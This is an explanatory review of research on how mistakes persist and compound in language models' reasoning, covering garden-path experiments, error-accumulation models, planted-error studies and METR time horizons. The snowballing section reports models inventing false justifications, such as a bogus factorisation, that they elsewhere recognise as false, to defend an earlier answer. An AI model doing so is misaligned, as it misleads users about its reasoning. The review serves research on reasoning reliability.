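Even a model that answers correctly might go on using the abandoned reading. Ding tested this by adapting the experiment in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed "While the nurse washed". The models were open ones from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Each received a complete sentence, and Ding then compared the probabilities it gave to two ways of beginning the next one:

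- *While the nurse washed the baby,*
- *While the nurse washed, the baby*

The words are the same and only the comma moves. In the first version, the baby is the object of "washed". In the second, the baby is the start of a new clause. The measure is the difference in log probability:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

A higher L means a stronger preference for treating "the baby" as a grammatical object. If the misreading of the deer sentence persists, it should raise L.

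It is not enough to compare L after the deer sentence with L after the same sentence with a comma. A model that has just seen a writer leave out a comma may leave out the next one too, which would also raise L. Swapping "hunted" for a verb like "slept" keeps the punctuation constant but changes the verb, and "hunted" may encourage objects regardless of how the sentence turns out. Ding therefore used all four combinations:

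| | Verb that can take an object | Verb that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No comma | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

The residue is then:

(L after *hunted*, no comma − L after *slept*, no comma) − (L after *hunted*, comma − L after *slept*, comma)

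Each bracket compares two sentences with the same punctuation, so a habit of leaving out commas cancels out. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of the verb itself. The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the conditions for misreading the sentence.

The residue was positive in all 22 models tested, and reliably so in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats (a nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms), which roughly doubles the odds of treating the baby as a grammatical object. This was 76% as large as the effect of Ding's comparison sentence, *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*, where the deer really is the object. The residue was also positive in every model on two further sets of sentences, one from Christianson and colleagues.

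The residue could still come from punctuation if models learn that this writer omits commas only after verbs that can take objects. Ding tested this with *While the man hunted they ran into the woods*, which omits the comma but doesn't invite the misreading, because "they" cannot be an object. After the same correction for the verb, the garden-path sentence raised L by 0.47 nats more than this one. About two thirds of the residue therefore depends on a noun that could have been the object.

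The words "hunted the deer" might also contribute to the residue simply by appearing together. They appear together in *While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods*, where the deer cannot be the object. This sentence produced only 12% of the residue in the typical model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two Qwen models, so the phrase alone accounts for part of the residue in some of the stronger models.

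### Where the residue comes from

When the model processes the next sentence, it could use the states for "the deer", which it computed under the wrong reading, or the states from "ran" onward, which can reflect the correct one.

Ding used activation patching to find out which it was, in nine models with between 1.4 and 70 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on the version with a comma, where "the deer" is a subject from the start, and save its states for "the deer" at every layer.
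2. Run the model on the garden-path sentence, overwrite its states for "the deer" with the saved ones, and recompute everything after them.
3. Measure L again, giving the next sentence access to the new states for "the deer" and the original states everywhere else.
4. Repeat step 3 the other way round, with the original states for "the deer" and the recomputed ones for "ran into the woods".

With new states for "the deer", 37% of the residue remained on average. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the estimate was 1%, with uncertainty ranges extending to about 20%. With new states for "ran into the woods", essentially all of it remained. When processing the later text, the models were using what they had computed before the conflicting word, even though more recent states with the corrected reading were available.

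Patching can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the reading being tested. To check for this, Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with states from a copy of the sentence that had a different lead-in but still had "the deer" as an object. This left between 70% and 111% of the residue in seven models, so most of the main patch's effect came from removing the object reading. The main patch had a weaker effect in Qwen3-8B-Base, where 71% of the residue remained.

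### A second effect in the opposite direction

The garden-path sentence also made models better prepared for another one. Ding measured this with the surprisal of "cried" in *While the nurse washed the baby cried*. The average change was close to zero, and its direction differed between models. The residue alone should have made "cried" more surprising, because the model would be more likely to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed".

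Ding explains this by saying that the models had also adapted to how the first sentence turned out. After a sentence in which a noun in this position became the subject of a new clause, they gave that outcome more probability the next time. Only the text in the context changes, not the weights. In 21 of 22 models, the adaptation was stronger when the conflicting word in the first sentence was more surprising. In another test, on five models, Ding kept the opening of the sentence fixed and varied only what came after "the deer". More surprising continuations produced more adaptation in the three models that had shown the pattern clearly before, but not in the other two. Ding used patching to trace this second effect mainly to the states for "ran into the woods".

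The adaptation also appeared when 12 of the models wrote their own continuations. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of their completions were new garden-path sentences without a comma. Because of these completions, most of the Llama and Qwen models showed the opposite of the human result. People had produced slightly more completions with an object after a garden-path sentence than after its comma version, whereas Llama-3.1-70B produced 17.6 percentage points fewer. When Ding excluded the new garden-path sentences, all 12 models produced more completions with an object after a garden-path sentence, as people had.

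### Residue and wrong answers

Ding asked the models comprehension questions about the sentences from Christianson and colleagues to test whether a model with a large residue has misunderstood the sentence. Like people, the models answered that the man hunted the deer more often after the garden-path version than after the comma version, and more often still when the ambiguous phrase was longer.

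But the sentences that produced more wrong answers did not produce a larger residue. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlation between the two across sentences ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Noisy measurement is not a good explanation, because both measures were fairly consistent between the two halves of Ding's data (reliabilities between 0.77 and 0.98). We therefore can't tell from a correct answer about a sentence whether the abandoned reading is still affecting what the model writes.

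### Corrected statements

Ding's last experiment comes closest to what happens in a reasoning trace, because the text first states something false and then explicitly corrects it:

*The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday. To confirm, the meeting is on*

The experiment used 200 such items, covering facts like days, places and professions. Ding compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday" as the next word. In the control, the first sentence was about something else (*The dinner is on Thursday*), so "Thursday" still appeared in the text but was never given as the day of the meeting.

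In eight of nine models, the corrected statement raised the odds of the old value by 0.6 to 2.3 nats relative to the control. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered them. This doesn't establish that the eight models "still prefer" the old value, as Ding concludes, because a model's odds can shift towards Thursday while it still nearly always answers Monday. The median shift in the eight models was about 1.7 nats, which multiplies the odds of the old value by 5.5. If Thursday had a 1% chance against Monday in the control, it would have about a 5% chance after the correction.

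Ding also blocked parts of the models' attention to find out how the old value reached the answer. In six models, preventing the answer from attending directly to the false statement made no difference, but preventing all the later text from attending to it removed the old value's influence. In these models, the old value reached the answer through the words in between, which include the correction. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew on the false statement more directly. Ding argues that in both cases, adding a correction works less well than removing the mistake.

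### From corrected sentences to reasoning traces

When a model writes "Wait, the question gives 23 apples, not 28," the sentence is much like Ding's corrections. The 28 is still in the prefix, along with the states the model computed when reading it. Ding's results suggest that the 28 may still influence the model somewhat, even if the final answer is correct.

They do not establish how large that influence would be. Ding's models wrote no reasoning before the measurements, and most of them were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or to reason at length. The experimenter also supplied the mistakes and corrections. In a real trace, a model that corrects itself usually repeats the right number and calculates with it over several lines. The right value is then available to later tokens from more places, which may weaken the old value's influence. But in Ding's experiment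 the old value often travelled through the intervening text, so extra lines might also carry it forward.

The effect would depend on how confident the model is at each step. A pull of 1.7 nats would rarely change an answer to which the model already gives 99% of the probability. If the model were evenly split between two values, the same pull would give the old value an 85% chance.

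## How one early error leads to others: models of accumulation and snowballing

Ding measured how one false statement affects the next word. A reasoning trace can run to hundreds of steps, and each step may add a new error or pass on an old one. Some researchers have argued that long traces must therefore fail.

### A fixed error rate

Suppose that every step has the same probability e of being wrong, whatever came before it, and that the model never repairs an error. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is then:

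P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 2%, the chance is 36% after 50 steps and 2% after 200. (These values of e, and the recovery rates below, are illustrations and not measurements.)

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a March 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) makes a related theoretical argument about tasks with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers.

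The same formula can support a more hopeful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to some level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

For s = 50%, a model with an error rate of 2% can finish tasks of about 35 steps, compared with 69 steps at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model finish much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues use the two assumptions only to build intuition, and say that real models don't have a constant error rate and may correct their mistakes.

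### Adding recovery

Now let the model get back on track with probability r at each step after an error. If Pₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then:

Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)Pₙ + r(1 − Pₙ)

The first term covers traces that were on track and stayed there, and the second covers traces that had gone wrong and recovered. Starting from a correct state, the solution is:

Pₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)](1 − e − r)ⁿ

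When r is zero, this reduces to the first formula. With e = 2% and r = 10%, the chance of being on track is about 83% after 50 steps and still 83% after 200, because by then new errors and repairs balance.

A constant r may overstate how often the model recovers, because an error might be easiest to fix straight away, before other steps depend on it. Suppose r is 10% on the first step after an error and halves on each step after that. The chance that the error is never repaired is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%, so the model repairs only about 19% of its errors.

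| Chance of being on track (e = 2%) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| Recovery fades, halving each step from 10% | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Constant recovery of 10% per step | 88% | 83% | 83% |

The second row is close to the first because a model that can't recover from 81% of its errors does about as well as one that never recovers but has an error rate of 1.6% instead of 2%. The decline stops if recovery stays available, but only slows if recovery fades quickly.

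Two people could therefore agree that a model gets 2% of its steps wrong and still expect very different results from a long trace, because they disagree about the recovery rate r and how it changes with distance from the error. r doesn't have to fall with distance, since an error can become much easier to notice later. For example, a wrong number of apples may look harmless for ten lines and then produce a negative number of apples. Experiments with planted errors try to measure recovery directly, and they find that models often recover on easy problems.

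### False claims in support of a first answer

Recovery might also fade because the model starts to defend its error. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4 with questions meant to make a model answer before doing the necessary work. A yes-or-no question invites an answer in the first word, and results from complexity theory suggest that a transformer cannot solve large enough cases of some problems while computing a single token.

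They wrote three sets of 500 questions:

- **Primes.** Is this number prime? The numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The answer was always no.
- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer was always no.

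The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A model that chose the wrong word then had nothing true to support it with, since a prime has no factorisation and the senator doesn't exist. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues extracted such claims and asked the same model about them in a new session. GPT-4 correctly said no when asked there whether 13 is a factor of 9677.

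| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The counts printed beside ChatGPT's 68.6% work out at 64%, which would lower its average slightly.)

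On average, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its false justifications and GPT-4 could identify 87%. In those cases, ignorance can't explain the false claim. Zhang and colleagues think the models were trying to stay consistent with their earlier answer, which was still in the context.

The error rates are an unreliable measure of ability because every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model that tended to answer "no" to questions about primes would get nearly all of them wrong, even if it weren't bad at arithmetic. Such a habit may partly explain why GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT. A similar habit could inflate the rates at which models rejected their own false factors, since the correct answer to every follow-up question about primes was "no". ChatGPT evidently didn't have that habit, since it rejected only 37% of its false factors.

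Checking a factor is also easier than finding one. The follow-up questions show that the models knew enough to reject their claims, but not that the first word caused those claims. A more direct test would have been to force the model to begin its answer to the same question with the other word. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the order of the reasoning and the answer, which was the next best test.

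### Reasoning before answering

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut ChatGPT's average error rate from 60.1% to 9.4% and GPT-4's from 83.4% to 3.9%. With this prompt, neither model got any senator questions wrong. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, hardly helped. Most of the original errors therefore came from answering too early.

The remaining errors still showed snowballing. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, and in 55 of them it made a claim that it could separately identify as false. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote at step 3 that city E had three onward flights, when it had only two. It then listed a third flight and, at step 4, chose it as the only promising route. In a separate session, it recognized that the flight didn't exist.

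This is a better model for errors in a reasoning trace than the 13 × 745 example, because the mistake occurs partway through and later steps build on it. But the evidence is weaker, since nearly all of ChatGPT's remaining mistakes were on flight questions and the GPT-4 sample has only 58 errors.

Reasoning models write their reasoning first by default, so they are seldom in the situation that produced error rates of 60% and 83%. Their training may also help. Under a scheme like R1-Zero's, a model earns no accuracy reward if it keeps building on a wrong step until it reaches a wrong answer, but it can earn that reward if it drops the step. The 67% and 87% shouldn't be read as rates for reasoning models, which can still commit to a bad step early in the trace.

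### More errors after errors

Even the formula with recovery assumes that e stays the same after an error. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires almost no reasoning. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

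The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly. If it correctly added 7 to a total that was already wrong, the turn still counted as correct. An earlier error could therefore lower the scores of later turns only by making new errors more likely.

The first models tested were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that failure rate until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns therefore fell as the task went on.

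Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

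Larger models handled length better, but they were no better at handling errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse as the experimenters added mistakes to it.

Sinha and colleagues cite snowballing as a related finding, but in snowballing the later error supports the earlier one, as when a model that has called a prime number composite needs a false factor to justify its answer. Adding wrongly on turn 100 does nothing to support a wrong sum on turn 12. The likelier explanation for these repeated mistakes is that training teaches models to continue a text in keeping with what it already contains, and a text full of wrong sums will probably contain more of them. If so, an error can lead to others even when no later step depends on it.

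The experiment varied the share of wrong answers in a long history, so it is harder to tell how much damage a single early error does. There is some evidence of self-conditioning in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of agents (models that act over many steps using tools) that had failed on three benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

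With thinking turned on, earlier errors no longer lowered the later accuracy of Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent the drop, so the reinforcement learning that Qwen3's thinking models received may explain the difference.

A simpler possibility is that the thinking models were immune to old errors because they ignored them. The setup removed their earlier traces from the context, and Sinha and colleagues read the new traces and found that the models didn't refer back to their previous answers. Consistent with this, a Gemma 3 model without thinking kept going for longer when it could see only the last few turns. Within a single trace, a model can't so easily ignore an earlier step, because it is still working through the argument that contains that step.

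Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, studied reasoning traces from five open-weight reasoning models with 9 to 120 billion parameters. They cut each trace after three quarters of its length and had the model write the rest again. On problems that a model solved only some of the time, it returned to a correct answer more often than to a wrong one in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. When its first answer was wrong, the model gave the same answer again between 14% and 62% of the time.

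So most of a failed trace does not usually determine the model's final answer. But the other 38% to 86% do not necessarily show recovery, because the new answer could also be wrong, or the original error might have come after the cut. A question also has many wrong answers and only one right one, which by itself makes wrong answers less likely to repeat.

### Tasks that take people many hours

If errors accumulated at a fixed rate with no recovery, long tasks would be very hard for models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on long tasks with the 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model is expected to complete half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

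The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. As an illustration, if each minute of human work is one step, a 27-hour task has 1,620 steps. If the model couldn't recover from errors, a 2% error rate per step would give it less than a one in a hundred trillion chance of success. To have a 50% chance, it could make only about one error in every 2,300 steps.

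An error rate that low is conceivable. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, when allowed to think, could add up 2,176 dictionary numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without recovery, this accuracy would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. A long time horizon therefore doesn't prove that a model repairs its mistakes, because a model that made few enough mistakes could reach the same horizon without repairing them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to both greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

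The pattern of successes is better evidence against a single fixed error rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a fixed error rate, it would have a 40% to 63% chance of succeeding on each task. METR normally makes six attempts per task, and at those odds all six would succeed or all six would fail on only 3% to 7% of tasks, compared with the roughly two thirds observed.

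GPT-5's failures must therefore depend heavily on the task. Some tasks probably contain a step that it nearly always gets wrong, or a wrong turn that it nearly always takes and doesn't recover from. This means e and r vary so much between tasks that an average of either predicts little about a particular task.

Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people longer were harder for the systems, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changed. If the error rate per minute were fixed, a model that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete only 21% of thirty-minute ones. The lack of change in that range counts against the simple formula only if tasks that take people longer also take models more steps,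 which isn't always true. A person may spend half an hour looking up something that a model already knows.

The 27-hour figure is also imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put this one anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The speed of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

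METR would not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. The simple formula suits such a list because a mistake on one problem doesn't affect the next and a perfect score requires getting every one right. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A programmer or an agent can run the code, see it fail and try something else. A model working through the cafeteria problem gets no error message when it writes 28 instead of 23, so its recovery rate may be much lower than an agent's.

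## Experiments that plant an error in the trace

Most experiments with planted errors follow the same basic procedure:

1. Give the model a problem and save the trace it writes.
2. Cut the trace at a chosen point, and change the last step or add a new one.
3. Let the model continue from there as if it had written the whole prefix itself.
4. Repeat step 3 several times, and compare the share of correct final answers with a baseline.

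For the cafeteria problem, an experimenter could cut the trace after its first line, change 23 apples to 28, and count how many continuations still reach the correct answer, 9. Some studies instead give the model a wrong opening that it did not write, or reuse the start of a failed attempt.

These experiments mostly use open models. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, point out that closed models generally accept a planted step only in the user's message, where the model may take it for part of the question.

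The results seem to conflict. In one large study, reasoning models recovered from nearly every planted error, but in several others they lost much of their accuracy after a bad opening.

### One wrong step in a correct trace

The optimistic result comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They kept only problems that every model had solved. They then cut each model's own correct trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes:

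- add a correct next step written by another model
- paraphrase the whole trace so far
- scatter random characters through the last step
- replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- add a wrong next step
- add a false mathematical fact
- replace the last step with the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic

The wrong steps and false facts came from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model instructed to make them sound plausible. Each reasoning model then continued each altered trace eight times. A problem counted as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

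By this measure, most of the models recovered almost perfectly from most of the changes. They did worse when the change came early, and the smallest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1, did worst throughout.

The five-out-of-eight rule can miss moderate drops in accuracy. If a planted step cut a model's chance of a correct answer from 100% to 90% on every problem, about 99.5% of problems would still count as recovered. But von Recum and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which requires all eight answers to be correct, and scores on it were generally high too.

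They also planted up to five wrong steps in the logic problems, starting 30% of the way through, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models.

| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 |
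| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The 63.4% probably overstates the harm from a single error. A model that has solved a problem once won't necessarily solve it again, so some of the smallest model's failures may not be caused by the planted step. The further fall to 45.6% is better evidence that wrong steps hurt the model's performance.

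Von Recum and colleagues had some models continue traces that others had started, to test whether recovery depends on the trace or on the model that continues it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, recovered on 97.1% of problems when continuing traces started by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on 99.3% when continuing its own. The smaller model recovered on 67.1% of problems from QwQ's traces and 65.3% from its own. Recovery in this test therefore depended mostly on the model that continued the trace. But all of these traces had been on course for a correct answer before the planted change, so the test doesn't show that a strong model can correct a weak model's failed attempt.

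### Expressions of doubt

After an insertion, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the next 20 sentences indicated a problem with the preceding reasoning. In unaltered traces, it flagged 15.3% of sentences. The share rose sharply after noise or a misleading insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

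The rise is more informative than the 15.3% baseline. In a validation set, the labeller wrongly flagged 12% of the sentences that expressed no doubt, so much of the baseline may be false alarms.

Von Recum and colleagues call doubt a central recovery mechanism, but it was only slightly more common in traces that ended correctly, and it also followed true insertions. When they gave the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 a correct next step from another model, it wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and then explained why. At least some of this doubt is a reaction to unfamiliar text, which the model then checks. That would help it catch planted errors, but it might not help with errors that resemble its own writing.

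Final accuracy also gives credit for silent recoveries, such as those Phan and colleagues observed.

### Harm from a paraphrase

Of the changes, the paraphrase reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it was supposed to be harmless. The paraphrased text expressed doubt in fewer sentences (6.8%), and the models kept to this more assertive style when they continued, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces, by 22% to 62% on average. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase removed hedges and self-corrections, and that the models then stopped checking their work.

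This explanation is plausible, but the result could have other causes. A paraphrase rewrites the entire prefix, whereas each of the other changes affects a single step. Some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals and judged 7% of the mathematics ones and 8% of the logic ones not to be equivalent. To isolate the effect of doubt, researchers would have to delete only the hedges.

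Probes trained on the models' later layers distinguished paraphrased traces from original ones with 99.6% accuracy. A change in wording is easy to detect, so this doesn't show that the change in style caused the wrong answers.

### The cost of recovering

A model can reach the right answer after an error but write more text to get there. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer on average, and a Wikipedia paragraph made it 53% to 665% longer. The ninth, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces about five times as long after a wrong step. But it did the same after a correct step from another model, so its extra length was not specifically due to fixing a mistake.

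### Openings about the wrong question

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the unhelpful text at the very start of the trace, before the model had written anything. They used five distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions from mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. The openings were of four kinds:

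| Opening | Content |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling that never mentions the problem |
| Irrelevant | A trace that solves a completely different question |
| Misdirecting | A trace that solves a slightly altered version of the question |
| Incorrect | A trace that solves the right question but reaches a wrong answer |

In one misdirecting example, the problem is to evaluate a polynomial at 8, but the trace starts by evaluating it at 6. This error is like starting the cafeteria problem with 28 apples, except that the trace may then continue for pages.

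Yang and colleagues first showed the models each opening and asked whether it was helpful. Most models were good at rejecting uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting openings, and the larger models were nearly perfect on the irrelevant ones. The models were poor at rejecting incorrect solutions, which is harder because it requires checking the work.

The models did much worse when the same text opened their own reasoning. All four kinds of opening reduced accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Adding an instruction to look for and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

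The models could therefore recognise irrelevant text when asked about it but often failed to reject it while solving a problem. This may be partly because the researchers told the models what to check in the first test, by asking whether the text had solved the given question or a different one. Nothing in the second test prompted the models to make that comparison.

Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant openings, which contained only the first 10% of a trace, even though larger models are usually better at reasoning. After such an opening, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other families of open reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. With longer irrelevant openings, models of all sizes did badly and the pattern weakened.

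They also read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant openings. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the wrong topic. It checked its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only a detail of the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it identified that it was working on the wrong question. In another nine, it returned to the right question only in its final response, after its reasoning had ended. The other five successes were correct by chance.

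These failures show that a word like "wait" is poor evidence of recovery, because a model can check its arithmetic carefully without checking whether it is solving the right problem.

Von Recum and colleagues also inserted unrelated reasoning, but only one sentence of it, and no earlier than 10% of the way through the trace. By then the model had usually begun work on the real problem. Even so, recovery was not always near-perfect. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated sentence at the 10% mark raised recovery by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so recovery without it must have averaged below 80%. The two studies disagree less about this kind of insertion than their conclusions suggest.

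### A wrong first step

Liao and colleagues started with unedited traces, sampling 64 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 and from Qwen3-8B. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. To score a first step, they ended the reasoning there and had the model answer immediately.

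On problems that R1 solved only some of the time, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the answer from the first step was wrong. The gap was 43% on the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33% on the easiest. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

This comparison doesn't show that a wrong first step causes a wrong final answer, because harder problems produce more of both, and sorting the problems into three groups only partly controls for difficulty. The scoring method also can't distinguish a mistaken first step from an unfinished one, since a model that has made a sound start but hasn't reached a result may guess wrongly when forced to answer.

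Liao and colleagues also found that the first step was closer in meaning to the final write-up than any later step was. This is weak evidence that the first step influenced the write-up, because both tend to restate the problem.

They then took the model's final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". They left the remaining text intact in one version and planted an error in the other by changing the correct result by 1 or by 10 wherever it still appeared.

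| Model | Accuracy after correct solution | Accuracy after altered solution | Tokens written after altered solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

A small change to one number lowered the first model's accuracy by 66 percentage points, from 94.8%. That starting accuracy was unusually high because the intact solution had practically given the model the answer. Working unaided, the model solves about 51% of AIME 2024 problems and 38% of AIME 2025 problems, according to *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025). Its unaided accuracy on the problems in this test was probably somewhat higher, because Liao and colleagues needed a correct solution to alter. Compared with solving the problems from scratch, the altered solution lowered accuracy by much less than 66 points.

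The R1 model wrote about 950 tokens after the intact solution and 1,120 after the altered one, whereas the other model wrote around 8,000 in both cases. The R1 model's short continuations suggest that it did little new work and often accepted the solution it was given, whether or not the number was right.

Liao and colleagues also used early steps to save computing time. They generated the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts, scored them with a separate model, and finished only the 16 with the highest scores. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. This is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about the influence of first steps, because a vote among 16 randomly chosen attempts can also come close to a vote among 64.

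### A benchmark of errors that are hard to escape

Liao and colleagues built their benchmark LaBoR ("Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning") from errors that a model had actually made. The 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 wrote 667 first steps for competition problems, and the researchers discarded those that led directly to a correct answer, which left 495. They then had that model and its 14-billion-parameter sibling continue from each remaining step, and discarded every step from which either model recovered. This left 301 steps, and they kept one per problem, or 53. These first steps averaged 1,355 tokens.

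Because of this filter, LaBoR contains errors that two models had already failed to overcome. Seven of the eight open models tested still scored only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they saw the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing and scored 47.2%. The losses are small partly because the problems are so hard, since an early error can't lower accuracy on a problem the model would have failed anyway.

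The same problem affects comparisons between models. Two models made by further training the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 lost about 9.5 points each, while the original lost 3.7. But the two further-trained models also solved many more of the problems unaided, so they had more points to lose, and their larger drops don't show that the extra training made them worse at recovering.

### Beginnings of failed attempts

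*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* uses a shorter wrong start. For each model, it selected ten AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and kept the first 15% of one failed attempt at each. The model then continued each of these beginnings 16 times. For both the distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, accuracy was almost 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch. The paper calls this the "prefix dominance trap". With ten problems per model, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

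The first 15% of a failed attempt might contain no error, because the model could have gone wrong later. The average loss therefore mixes harmless beginnings with damaging ones, and the loss from a beginning that contains a serious error could be well above 20 points.

The paper's remedy is to let several attempts at the same problem exchange information. At regular intervals, the model summarizes each attempt in up to 256 tokens, and each attempt receives summaries of some of the others. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1, this reduced the gap from 19.88 points to 7.81. In broader tests, summaries that differed from the receiving attempt's own reasoning usually helped more than similar ones. A summary from another attempt gives the model something outside its own prefix to compare its reasoning with, as an error message does for an agent running code.

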